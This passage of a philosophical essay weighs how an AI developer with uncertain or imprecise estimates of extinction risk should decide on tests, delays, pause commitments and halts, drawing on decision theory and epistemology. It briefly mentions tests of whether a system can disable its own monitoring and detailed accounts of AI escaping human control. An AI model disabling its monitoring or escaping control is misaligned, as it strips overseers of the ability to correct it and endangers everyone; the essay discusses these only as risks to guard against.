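(1 − *w*) × fewest expected deaths + *w* × most expected deaths.

A lower score is better. With equal weights, launching scores about 410 million and delaying about 215 million. She must delay whenever *w*, the weight on the worst case, is above about 2.3 percent. A weight of 1 gives maximin. If the weight is 0, only the best case counts and she should launch.

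An obvious problem with Hurwicz's method is that the evidence doesn't determine *w*. In this example, choosing *w* has the same effect as choosing a sharp credence between 0.01 and 10 percent, which the developer said she had no grounds to do. But we could see *w* as a measure of how cautious she should be when she doesn't know the odds, which is partly a moral question. A weight below 2.3 percent would be hard to defend to the people whose lives depend on her decision.

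Maximin has the opposite fault. It uses only the worst probability in the range, so one pessimistic forecast can determine what she has to do. If the top of her range were 0.1 percent, the precaution would save at most 4.1 million lives and lose 10 million, so she should launch under every rule. A firm sceptic will therefore want to lower the top of the range, and she can if she has evidence against the higher figures. But if she objects that nobody has any basis for an estimate, she can't also claim to know that the risk is below 0.1 percent.

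### When the cost of delay is uncertain too

The figure of 10 million lives is no better founded than the estimates of extinction risk. The system might prevent only a tenth of those deaths, in which case the delay would lead to about a million deaths. Delay could also do far more damage if it lets a reckless competitor take the lead. If that competitor raises the risk of extinction by six percentage points, that adds about 490 million expected deaths.

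The next table shows the results if the cost is also imprecise and any cost in the range could go with any probability of extinction between 0.01 and 10 percent. Launching now still means between 820,000 and 820 million expected deaths.

| Lives lost through delay | Expected deaths if she delays | Maximin | E-admissibility and maximality | Equal weight on best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400,000 | 410,000 to 410 million | delay | delay | delay |
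| 10 million | 10.4 to 420 million | delay | either | delay |
| 1 to 100 million | 1.4 to 510 million | delay | either | delay |
| 1 to 500 million | 1.4 to 910 million | launch | either | launch |

In the last row, delay has a worse worst case than launching, so maximin, which seemed to favour caution about AI, now recommends launching. The mixed rule also recommends launching, whatever weight she gives to the worst case, because launching has fewer expected deaths at both extremes. Yet if the risk of extinction is 10 percent and the delay causes only a million deaths, delaying would save 409 million people. Neither rule takes this into account, because each uses only the extremes of one option at a time.

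This sensitivity makes cheating possible. A developer who wants to launch can escape the maximin requirement by imagining a sufficiently reckless rival, and a campaigner can strengthen it by imagining a sufficiently dangerous machine. The ends of both ranges therefore need evidence. A developer who cites a reckless rival should be able to say who it is, how far behind it is, and why two months would matter.

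The first row is different because the precaution loses so few expected lives. It loses at most 400,000 and saves at least 410,000 even if the lowest estimate of the risk is correct, so it saves more than it loses at every point in both ranges. All four rules therefore require it. Precautions of this kind come closest to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the developer can adopt one without settling on a probability.

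### Elga's case for sharp credences

Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that there is no satisfactory way to act on imprecise credences. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and many philosophers would say that your credence should cover a range, perhaps from 10 to 80 percent.

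Now someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If *p* is the probability of toothpaste, the expected values in dollars are

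A: 15 − 25*p*,

B: 25*p* − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 60 percent and Bet B if it is above 40 percent, so anyone with a sharp credence takes at least one. But if your credence ranges from 10 to 80 percent, each bet is good at some probabilities and bad at others. If you consider each bet by itself, the permissive rules let you refuse A and then B. Maximin requires you to refuse both, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range.

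The developer could make a similar mistake with her two-month precaution. Suppose the tests produce nothing useful until they finish, and she begins them, as E-admissibility permits. When she reconsiders after a month, finishing would mean another 5 million deaths but save between 410,000 and 410 million lives, so E-admissibility also permits her to stop and launch. If she does, the delay will have led to 5 million deaths without reducing the risk, and launching at the start would have been better whatever the risk was. A developer with a sharp credence who thought the tests worth starting would also think them worth finishing, unless she learned something new.

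One reply is that she should choose a plan and stick to it. Launching immediately and finishing the tests are both reasonable plans, while stopping halfway is not. Elga objects to this kind of solution because it makes the developer's obligations depend on the past in a strange way. Suppose a second developer hasn't begun any tests but could run a one-month test with the same costs and benefits as finishing the first developer's. Both now face the same prospects, but only the first is required to test.

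That result is odd but not obviously wrong. The first developer has already imposed a burden on other people, which made sense only if she was going to complete the tests. In *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply to Elga that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that he relies on overly strong assumptions about rationality. Elga's argument still gives a developer who uses a permissive rule a practical reason to decide in advance how long her tests will run, and to change that only in response to new evidence.

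Elga's argument would not help the sceptic even if it succeeded. It would show that she must adopt some definite credence, however little evidence she has. If that credence were above 0.24 percent, she would have to delay in the original example. If she chose a lower one, she would have to give up her complaint that no single number is justified.

### Cluelessness

A more troubling possibility is that we can't tell whether precautions do any good at all. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The nets save lives, so they seem clearly better. But saving lives also changes the size of future populations, which affects economies and the environment for a very long time. These indirect effects could be much larger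 than the direct ones, and we have little idea whether they are good or bad overall.

Mogensen thinks our credences about such effects should be imprecise. If the range is wide enough, the nets are better at some probabilities and worse at others, so maximality doesn't require a donor to prefer them. He concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that takes our uncertainty seriously, gives proper weight to the far future, and still supports most effective altruists' priorities. He doesn't offer his argument as a reason to stop buying nets.

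Unpredictable consequences don't always cause this problem. Helping an old woman across the road might delay a driver, change whom he meets and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it might equally prevent one. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves holds that we can let such possibilities cancel out, because we have no more reason to expect one than the other. The problem arises when we have real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects in both directions.

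A long pause in AI development could well be a case of this sort. It gives researchers time to make systems safer, but it may also benefit less careful developers. Suppose we can say only that the effect of a pause would be somewhere between lowering the probability of extinction by two percentage points and raising it by one. The expected effect would then be somewhere between 164 million lives saved and 82 million lost. Maximality permits the developer either to pause or to carry on, and having good intentions doesn't help her work out which is better.

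This doubt applies much less to ordinary testing. A developer who checks privately whether her system can disable its own monitoring might make things worse, since a poor test could give her false confidence. But nobody has similarly strong reasons to expect the test to cause an extinction and to expect it to prevent one. The doubt also shrinks if she considers only people alive now, because Mogensen's argument depends mostly on effects on distant generations.

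Duties of care don't seem to depend on knowing an action's total effect on history. A driver doesn't know whether the child behind her car would grow up to do more good than harm, but she must still look, because the child has a claim not to be run over. If cluelessness about the distant future excused an AI developer from taking care, it would excuse the driver too.

### How imprecision changes the duty

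A developer with an imprecise credence has the best excuse for skipping a precaution when it is expensive and worthwhile only at probabilities in the upper part of her range, or when the precaution could itself cause a disaster. In the first case she also needs a permissive decision rule, and such rules are easier to accept when a person is choosing only for herself. An engineer who knows only that a bridge can carry somewhere between 5 and 50 tonnes must not open it to 20-tonne lorries just because some reasonable estimates would make it safe. If closing the bridge would cut a town off from its only hospital, his decision becomes much harder. A developer who says that delay would cause deaths is claiming to face a similar decision, and she needs to show that the claim is true.

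Imprecision can also make the duty stronger than it would be for someone with a low, sharp credence. A developer who is confident that the risk is 0.01 percent has good reason not to take the two-month delay, because it would lose 9.6 million more lives than it saved. If she then admits that she can't rule out 10 percent, maximin requires the delay, and so does the mixed rule with nearly any weight. She also has more reason to investigate. Launching is better by 9.6 million lives if the risk is 0.01 percent, but delaying is better by 400 million if it is 10 percent, so evidence about which figure is nearer the truth would be very valuable.

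She can't treat an unknown probability as zero. Zero is a sharp credence, and someone who objects that nobody has evidence for 1 percent has no better evidence for 0. When a permissive rule allows her to launch, it is because her range includes probabilities below 0.24 percent, and those still give her reason to take less demanding precautions. If she stretched the range down to one in a trillion, the permissive rules would let her skip almost any precaution that would lead to deaths. But even at that probability, at $10 million a life, halving the risk would be worth about $41,000 to people now alive, which might pay for a few days of an engineer's time.

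She should also check which assumptions her lowest estimate depends on. Another commenter on the AI as Normal Technology essay points out that if astronomers were certain of deflecting any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. The AI case is harder to judge because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, and it is unclear what the risk would be if they didn't. If a sceptic's estimate of 0.01 percent depends on developers testing their systems carefully, a developer can't use it to justify skipping the tests.

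## The claimed right to act on one's best estimate

A developer who feels she has studied the probabilities long enough, and who thinks AI is safe to build, may say that nobody can ask more of her than to act on her own best estimate. "Best estimate" could mean three things, and each would excuse her from something different. It could mean the outcome she thinks most likely, which is that AI doesn't kill everyone. It could mean the probability she considers most accurate, such as 1 percent. Or it could mean her considered judgment that AI won't kill everyone, which she treats as settled.

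### Acting as if the likeliest outcome will happen

Someone with a 1 percent credence in extinction and someone with a 49 percent credence both think survival is more likely. If people were always entitled to act as though the most likely outcome were certain, both could ignore the danger completely. Nobody would have a reason to insure a house either, since it probably won't burn down.

The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated the problem with a medical example, which Feldman retells. In Jackson's version, a doctor must choose among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she knows one of the other drugs would be better.

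Jackson also gives the doctor a choice between two drugs. One has a 90 percent chance of curing John and a 10 percent chance of killing him, while the other has a 50 percent chance of curing him and no side effects. The first drug is more likely to give the best result, yet she should prescribe the second.

If the first drug had a 99 percent chance of curing John and a 1 percent chance of killing him, it would still be a bad treatment for a rash but a very good one for a cancer that would otherwise kill him within a year. A cure is the most likely outcome in both cases, so knowing the most likely outcome isn't enough for the doctor to decide what to prescribe. Feldman doubts that telling people to maximise expected utility makes utilitarianism any more practical, but the doctor hardly needs a calculation to see that curing a rash isn't worth a real chance of death.

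Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions weigh the harm of different errors rather than simply acting on what is probably true. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because they consider it worse to convict the innocent.

Acting on the most likely outcome does little harm when the possible mistakes are about equally bad. If a driver at a fork thinks the restaurant is probably on the left, she should turn left. This reasoning doesn't extend to a developer deciding whether to test her system, because running an unnecessary test wastes a month, while skipping a necessary one kills everyone.

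### Acting on one's own probability

A developer can more reasonably say that she may use her own credence of 1 percent instead of Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, since she can't believe a number just because somebody else does. But a credence of 1 percent is enough for the expected-harm argument, so if she acts on it, she has to take account of 82 million expected deaths.

Acting on her own estimate can still excuse a developer from precautions that are worthwhile only at higher probabilities of catastrophe. In the earlier example, a two-month delay was worthwhile only above a probability of about 0.24 percent, so a developer who put the probability at 0.01 percent could refuse the delay, but one who put it at 1 percent could not.

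Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. A credence of 0.01 percent is 1,000 times that limit. The comparison leaves out AI's benefits, which could be much larger than those of a flight, so it is too strict as a test of whether to build AI. It is more persuasive as a test of whether a risk deserves serious attention, and all three of the sceptic's credences are far above the limit.

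### Treating the question as settled

People usually reason from outright beliefs, not from probabilities, and a developer who believes that AI is safe may want to do the same.

Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that we should treat something as a reason for acting only if we know it. In one of their examples, someone holds a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. A stranger offers her a cent for it. She reasons that she will lose, so the ticket will bring her nothing and she should take the cent. This is absurd, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley think the reasoning fails because she doesn't know that she will lose. They also consider a doctor negligent if he uses a needle without knowing that it is safe, even if it turns out to be clean.

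The ticket holder's chance of winning is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percent, and LeCun reportedly puts the chance of AI doom no higher than that. If that chance stops her from knowing that she will lose, then a sceptic whose evidence leaves a 0.01 percent chance of extinction doesn't know that AI is safe.

The sceptic might answer that her remaining doubt is only nerves. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss someone who knows she has turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving home. They are inclined to say that she shouldn't go back to check, though we would forgive her if she did. But that person saw herself turn the pot off, and nobody has comparable evidence about advanced AI. If the sceptic's 1 percent reflects gaps in the evidence, the sceptic is more like the ticket holder.

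Other philosophers reject the knowledge requirement. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* replies to Hawthorne and Stanley that people may properly rely on things they don't know. Schwarz points out that we often don't know which option will turn out best, so we have to choose one with a good chance of success and fairly small drawbacks. Hawthorne and Stanley can accept many such choices, because they allow people to act on what they know about the chances. Neither answer helps the developer settle the question. If she acts on her knowledge that AI is 99 percent likely to be safe, she also has to consider the 1 percent chance that it isn't.

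Philosophers also dispute whether high stakes can take away knowledge that a person would otherwise have. *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath 2014) begins with a story by the Victorian philosopher William Clifford. A shipowner suspects that his old ship needs repairs, but he talks himself into believing it is safe and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

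Fantl and McGrath compare the shipowner to a visitor at a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. The visitor has nothing at stake, and we would normally say that she knows the ship is seaworthy. But a placard would not entitle an owner to fill the ship with passengers. Fantl and McGrath conclude that the visitor can know something that the owner doesn't, even if they have the same evidence. By the same reasoning, a newspaper columnist might know that a new AI system is safe while its developer, who has read the same reports, does not.

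They defend this conclusion with a case in which the owner tells his son the ship is seaworthy. The son agrees and infers that it will return safely from a modest voyage. He then can't reasonably deny that an inspection would waste money, because a seaworthy ship would pass. If the owner knew the ship was seaworthy, he could use that fact to justify skipping the inspection. But he clearly ought to inspect the ship, so he doesn't know that it is seaworthy.

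Hawthorne and Stanley think this explanation is backwards. They hold that the owner may not rely on the ship's being seaworthy because he doesn't know that it is, whereas Fantl and McGrath infer that he doesn't know it from the fact that he may not rely on it. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014) that because nobody can consider every possibility in every decision, it is useful to be disposed to treat some things as true. They identify belief with such a disposition, but they allow high stakes to override it. On their account, a developer can believe that AI is safe and still weigh the probability that it isn't before a launch.

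Baron Reed defends the opposing view in a reply to Fantl and McGrath. He argues that some of their principles have counterexamples and that we can explain our reactions to such cases without supposing that stakes affect knowledge. If he is right, either the owner and the museum visitor both know that the ship is seaworthy or neither does. But the owner should still have the ship inspected, so we would have to say that knowing something doesn't always entitle a person to stake other people's lives on it.

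The dispute therefore makes little difference to what the developer must do. She can treat the question as settled for some systems, such as a spam filter, which she knows won't exterminate humanity. But if she thinks an advanced system has a 1 percent chance of doing so, either she doesn't know that it won't, or she knows it only in a sense that doesn't excuse her from checking.

### Whose judgment should count

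The developer can also defend herself without a theory of knowledge. Everyone has to act on some judgment, and even if she defers to experts, she relies on her own judgment about which to trust. The experts disagree, and none of them has automatic authority over her. If she had to wait until everyone agreed, she might never be able to act.

If every regulator must approve a new technology, the one with the highest estimate of its danger decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose there are five regulators, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one overestimates the danger tenfold is 87 percent. With 20 regulators, it is over 99.9 percent.

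Some historical examples support acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did great good by acting on their own judgment, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay adds that people who act alone already face many obstacles, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, so another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress.

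These are good reasons to tolerate people with unpopular opinions, but few of the examples resemble releasing a dangerous AI system. Tubman risked her own life for other people's freedom. If Semmelweis had been wrong about hand-washing, hardly anyone would have died of it, and doctors could have stopped. The essay also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. He did decide on behalf of millions of people, but he did so by declining to pass on an alarm that might have started a war.

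A developer who isn't automatically bound by other people's estimates of the risk can't assume that they are bound by hers. A climber may accept a 1 percent chance of dying on a mountain because she bears most of the loss if she has misjudged the route. If a developer misjudges the risk from AI and causes a catastrophe, people who disagreed with her die too. Whatever the correct account of imposing risks on others, a right to risk one's own life on an estimate doesn't include a right to risk other people's lives.

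She also has to investigate enough to be entitled to her opinion, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, imagines two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. One is counting the town's residents and need only knock, look in and shout. The other is about to demolish the house, so she should check every room, perhaps twice. Guerrero notes that if the demolisher only knocks and shouts, we can say either that her belief is unjustified or that it is justified but she mustn't act on it. He thinks these descriptions ultimately differ little.

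In another of his examples, a president consults a wide range of experts before signing a law that still does more harm than good. A dogsitter rolls a heavy wheelbarrow over a dog's tail because he believes Descartes's teaching that animals are machines, though he has never opened the magazines on his own table that explain otherwise. Both act sincerely, but only the dogsitter is to blame, because the president did enough to find out whether she was right and he did not.

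Gowers describes his own earlier objections to AI risk as "layer-1 arguments", which come to mind immediately and already have well-known replies. One was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The replies might not refute such an argument, but a developer who relies on it without looking at them is more like the dogsitter than the president.

Guerrero's main principle is that someone who knows she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is blameworthy if she kills it, unless she believes she has a substantial moral reason to do so. He applies this to a man who remains unsure about the moral status of pigs and kills one because he likes the taste. Guerrero also proposes related principles for other kinds of uncertainty, including one against shooting into a place where someone might be.

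A sceptic about AI can reply that she is much surer than that. Guerrero admits that his principle seems too strict for someone who is 95 percent sure that trees have no significant moral status and would like to use paper. He considers limiting it to people who are less than about 80 percent sure. That would excuse every sceptic, since someone with a 1 percent credence in extinction is 99 percent sure that AI won't cause it. But the same cut-off for driving would excuse someone who is only 85 percent sure that she won't hit anybody on her way to work. No single level of confidence is enough for every action, because how sure we need to be depends on what happens if we are wrong. This is also why the person with the demolition crew has to search the house more thoroughly.

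Guerrero's exception for substantial moral reasons matters more to the developer. It covers saving people from fatal diseases but not beating a competitor to market. Yet a reason to build AI eventually may not be a reason to launch it before a useful test. Guerrero imagines a driver telling someone her driving has harmed, "I knew this was a non-trivial possibility, but I really hate the bus." A developer who skips a cheap test needs a better explanation than a preference like the driver's.

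### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Even a developer who may act on her own estimate has to make sure that it includes the possibility of her own error. When she says that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, she usually has an argument for it, perhaps that her system has no goals of its own or that people could always switch it off. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

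P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that her argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 5 percent if it does. (The 5 percent matches the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.) The probability of catastrophe is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times her original figure, and it raises the expected deaths from 8,200 to about 4.1 million. The next table makes the same adjustment to the sceptic's other figures.

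| Probability if the argument is sound | With a 1% chance of a serious mistake | With a 10% chance of a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04% | 1.4% |
| 0.38% | 0.43% | 0.84% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.51% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The adjustment hardly changes an estimate of 1 percent, but it raises an estimate of 0.01 percent about sixfold. If the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, it makes little difference whether the argument gives 0.01 percent or one in a million.

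A 1 percent chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Arguments about future AI are usually much less precise than calculations about bombs, and harder to check.

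A closer comparison is a particle physics safety analysis that put the risk from killer strangelets at less than 2 in a billion for each year that a collider ran. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, critics found that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. The corrected limit on the risk was even lower than the original, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

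*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing black holes at a later collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any realistic chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that.

NASA's managers were similarly confident before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Price reports that they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' figure and 22 percent at the engineers'. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the boosters argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but their own managers overruled them.

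If a developer's credence of 1 percent already accounts for the ways she could be wrong, she should not adjust it for them again. But accounting for them makes a very low credence harder to defend. Suppose the risk would be 5 percent if her argument for a low risk failed. An overall credence of 0.01 percent then allows at most a 1-in-500 chance that the argument fails. A credence of one in a million allows at most 1 in 50,000, and few people have that good a record with arguments about new technology.

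Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a mistake could also mean the danger is lower than she thinks, but an estimate of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. At 1 percent there is more room for error in both directions.

Another worry is that nobody can prove an action safe, so the argument might forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way dropping one could destroy the world, so it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would. This reply does not work for advanced AI, because there are detailed accounts of how a system could escape human control and few of how testing it could end the world.

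Independent arguments can reduce the adjustment. If the developer has two arguments that the risk is one in a million, each with a separate 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 170,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. This calculation holds only if the failure of one argument doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. "The system has no harmful goals" and "it would let us switch it off" may both be wrong if researchers have misunderstood how training affects the system.

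### Why the most optimistic developer acts

A developer also has to consider why she is the one about to launch. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on her own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

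*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to AI. Other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a system.

Suppose a system's true risk is 1 percent, and launching it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.24 percent. Each developer's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. A single developer would wrongly launch a third of the time. If five developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one launches is

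1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%.

A developer who understands this can correct her estimate. For example, she might estimate the risk at 0.1 percent but know that she could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and consider true risks of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely. Their average is 0.37 percent, so allowing for her own error already rules out a launch. She then learns that four other developers could have launched but declined because their risk estimates were too high. If the true risk were 0.01 percent, none of them would have declined. The chance that all four would decline is 1 in 81 if the risk is 0.1 percent and 16 in 81 if it is 1 percent. Her estimate should therefore rise from 0.37 to about 0.95 percent.

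Her correction should be smaller if the others all relied on the same alarming report, since their estimates would not be independent. It should also be smaller if they declined for some other reason, such as a shortage of money.

The leading AI companies are all releasing systems, so none of them is a lone optimist. Their agreement is weak evidence of safety, though, because they all profit from the releases. The people most worried about AI may also have left these companies or never joined them. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research attracts people who expect AI to be unusually powerful, which could raise estimates of the risk. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

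Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in the group would do. They admit that the principle might not have worked well in the past, since mavericks often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. But a developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without giving everyone a veto. Schubert suggests that people in this position could talk before acting or agree on a way to decide together. A commenter on the essay about mavericks advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The developer can keep arguing that the risk is 0.1 percent while using the higher figure to decide whether to launch.

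She has less reason to defer when she is the only one who wants to be careful. If she runs an extra test that four competitors considered unnecessary, and they were right, the loss is mostly her own company's time and money, unless the test also delays something that would save lives.

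## Which precautions a small credence can require

A private test and a worldwide halt are both precautions, but the test might take up a few weeks of a company's staff time, while the halt could delay cures by a decade. A sceptic whose credence in catastrophe is too low to justify a halt hasn't shown that it is too low to justify a test. She has to judge separately whether each measure does enough good to justify its downsides.

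Suppose a measure costs the equivalent of *C* lives and removes a share *s* of the risk, and *N* lives are at stake. For someone with credence *p*, it saves *psN* lives in expectation, so it is worth taking if

*p* > *C*/(*sN*).

The right-hand side is the measure's *break-even credence*. We can convert money into lives at the $10 million each that Jones uses.

Two measures illustrate the calculation, with 8.2 billion lives at stake. The first costs $100 billion, the equivalent of 10,000 lives, and removes 1 percent of the risk. Its break-even credence is 10,000 divided by 82 million, or about 0.012 percent. The second is the two-month delay from the earlier example, which would lose 10 million lives and halve the risk. Its break-even credence, as before, is about 0.24 percent.

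| Credence | Lives saved by the first measure (cost 10,000) | Lives saved by the second (cost 10 million) | Worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820,000 | 41 million | both |
| 0.38% | about 310,000 | about 16 million | both |
| 0.01% | 8,200 | 410,000 | neither |

At a credence of 0.01 percent, the first measure fails narrowly. It would pass if it removed 1.3 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, and nobody can estimate such effects that precisely. Few precautions cost as much as $100 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the same 1 percent of the risk would break even at a credence of about 1 in 820,000, so even a very firm sceptic would have reason to take it.

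The share *s* has to be a share of the total risk. If a test halves the danger from one company's system, and that system accounts for a hundredth of the total risk, the test removes only 0.5 percent of the total. Any danger a measure creates, for example by helping a reckless rival, also reduces *s*.

Each measure also weakens the case for the next. If someone with a credence of 0.38 percent adopts less burdensome precautions that remove half the risk, 0.19 percent remains, and the two-month delay is no longer justified. So it makes sense to begin with the measures that remove the most risk for each life lost or dollar spent.

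### From research to a halt

The next table ranks some real kinds of precaution by cost. The costs and effects are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Cost in lives | Share of the risk removed | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research into the risk ($100 million) | 10 | 0.01% | 0.0012% |
| Testing before release ($200 million) | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| Outside evaluation ($300 million) | 30 | 0.1% | 0.0004% |
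| Incident reporting ($1 billion) | 100 | 0.1% | 0.0012% |
| Commitment to pause for two months if warning signs appear | 200,000 | 10% | 0.024% |
| Slower release, by two months | 10 million | 50% | 0.24% |
| Worldwide halt for ten years | 620 million | 90% | 8.4% |

On these figures, someone with a credence of 0.01 percent should support the first four measures, and someone with a credence of 0.38 or 1 percent should support everything except the halt. But the last three rows assume that AI would prevent every death from the day of its release. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the break-even credences in those rows would be a tenth as high. The halt would then break even at 0.84 percent, so a sceptic at 1 percent should support it, and the commitment to pause would be worthwhile even at 0.01 percent.

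The commitment to pause costs much less on average than an unconditional delay because the warning signs usually don't appear. The table supposes that they have a 2 percent chance of appearing and that a fifth of the danger lies in the cases where they do. Pausing only in those cases has a fiftieth of the expected cost of always pausing and is a fifth as effective. This works only if the developer can recognise the signs and keeps the commitment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of twelve published company safety policies, in which nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Companies can rewrite such policies. Anthropic's policy once listed large-scale cyberattacks as a danger for which it had not yet defined a threshold, and a new version in February 2026 dropped the category without defining one.

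Incident reporting lets people learn from small failures before a large one. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* quotes Russell, a computer scientist, as saying that the head of one AI company privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. If executives think this, they have a strong reason to publish their near misses, which might persuade governments to regulate without a disaster.

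Testing each AI system separately can also miss dangers that build up across many systems. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares these dangers to weaknesses in a banking system. Before the last financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. Regulators weren't alarmed, because banks could cover one another's shortfalls until they reached a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks we need similar ways to measure how vulnerable our institutions are to AI. Governments would probably have to run such tests, since no single developer can see the whole system.

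Unlike the cheaper measures, a halt would achieve little if one company did it alone. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but an American ban would not bind other countries. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate a halt. If only one company stopped, the share in the last row might be 1 percent instead of 90, though the cost would also be far smaller.

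### Paying to find out

Research and testing are especially valuable to someone who is unsure of the probability, because they can change her decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the risk is 0.01 percent and a 1 percent chance that it is 10 percent. Her overall credence is about 0.11 percent, too low to justify the two-month delay, so without more evidence she should launch. If she could learn which figure was right, she would delay only if it was 10 percent, and that would save 400 million lives after subtracting those lost to the delay. Since there is a 1 percent chance of this, the information is worth 4 million lives in expectation. It would be worth waiting 23 days for, even if each day of waiting meant 170,000 more deaths.

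Real tests are less reliable. Suppose hers misses the danger half the time and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where the risk is only 0.01 percent. An alarm would raise her credence to about 0.5 percent, which is enough to justify the delay. In expectation, the test would save 2 million lives by catching half the dangerous cases and lose about 950,000 through delays after false alarms. The net gain of about a million lives would still justify waiting six days for the test.

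Information has no value in this calculation if it can't change her decision. Whatever the test showed, a developer certain that the risk was exactly 0.01 percent would launch, and one certain that it was 10 percent would delay. Few people could defend either certainty. Gowers treats his uncertainty as a reason to want as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

For the same reason, it helps to take steps she can reverse. If she waits a week and learns nothing alarming, she can launch the week after, but she can't undo a launch that has killed everyone. Short of catastrophe, some releases are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people can copy them and remove the safeguards. Even a model on the company's servers becomes harder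 to withdraw as more businesses rely on it. A long halt may also be hard to reverse if the treaty imposing it outlasts the reasons for it.

### The precautionary principle

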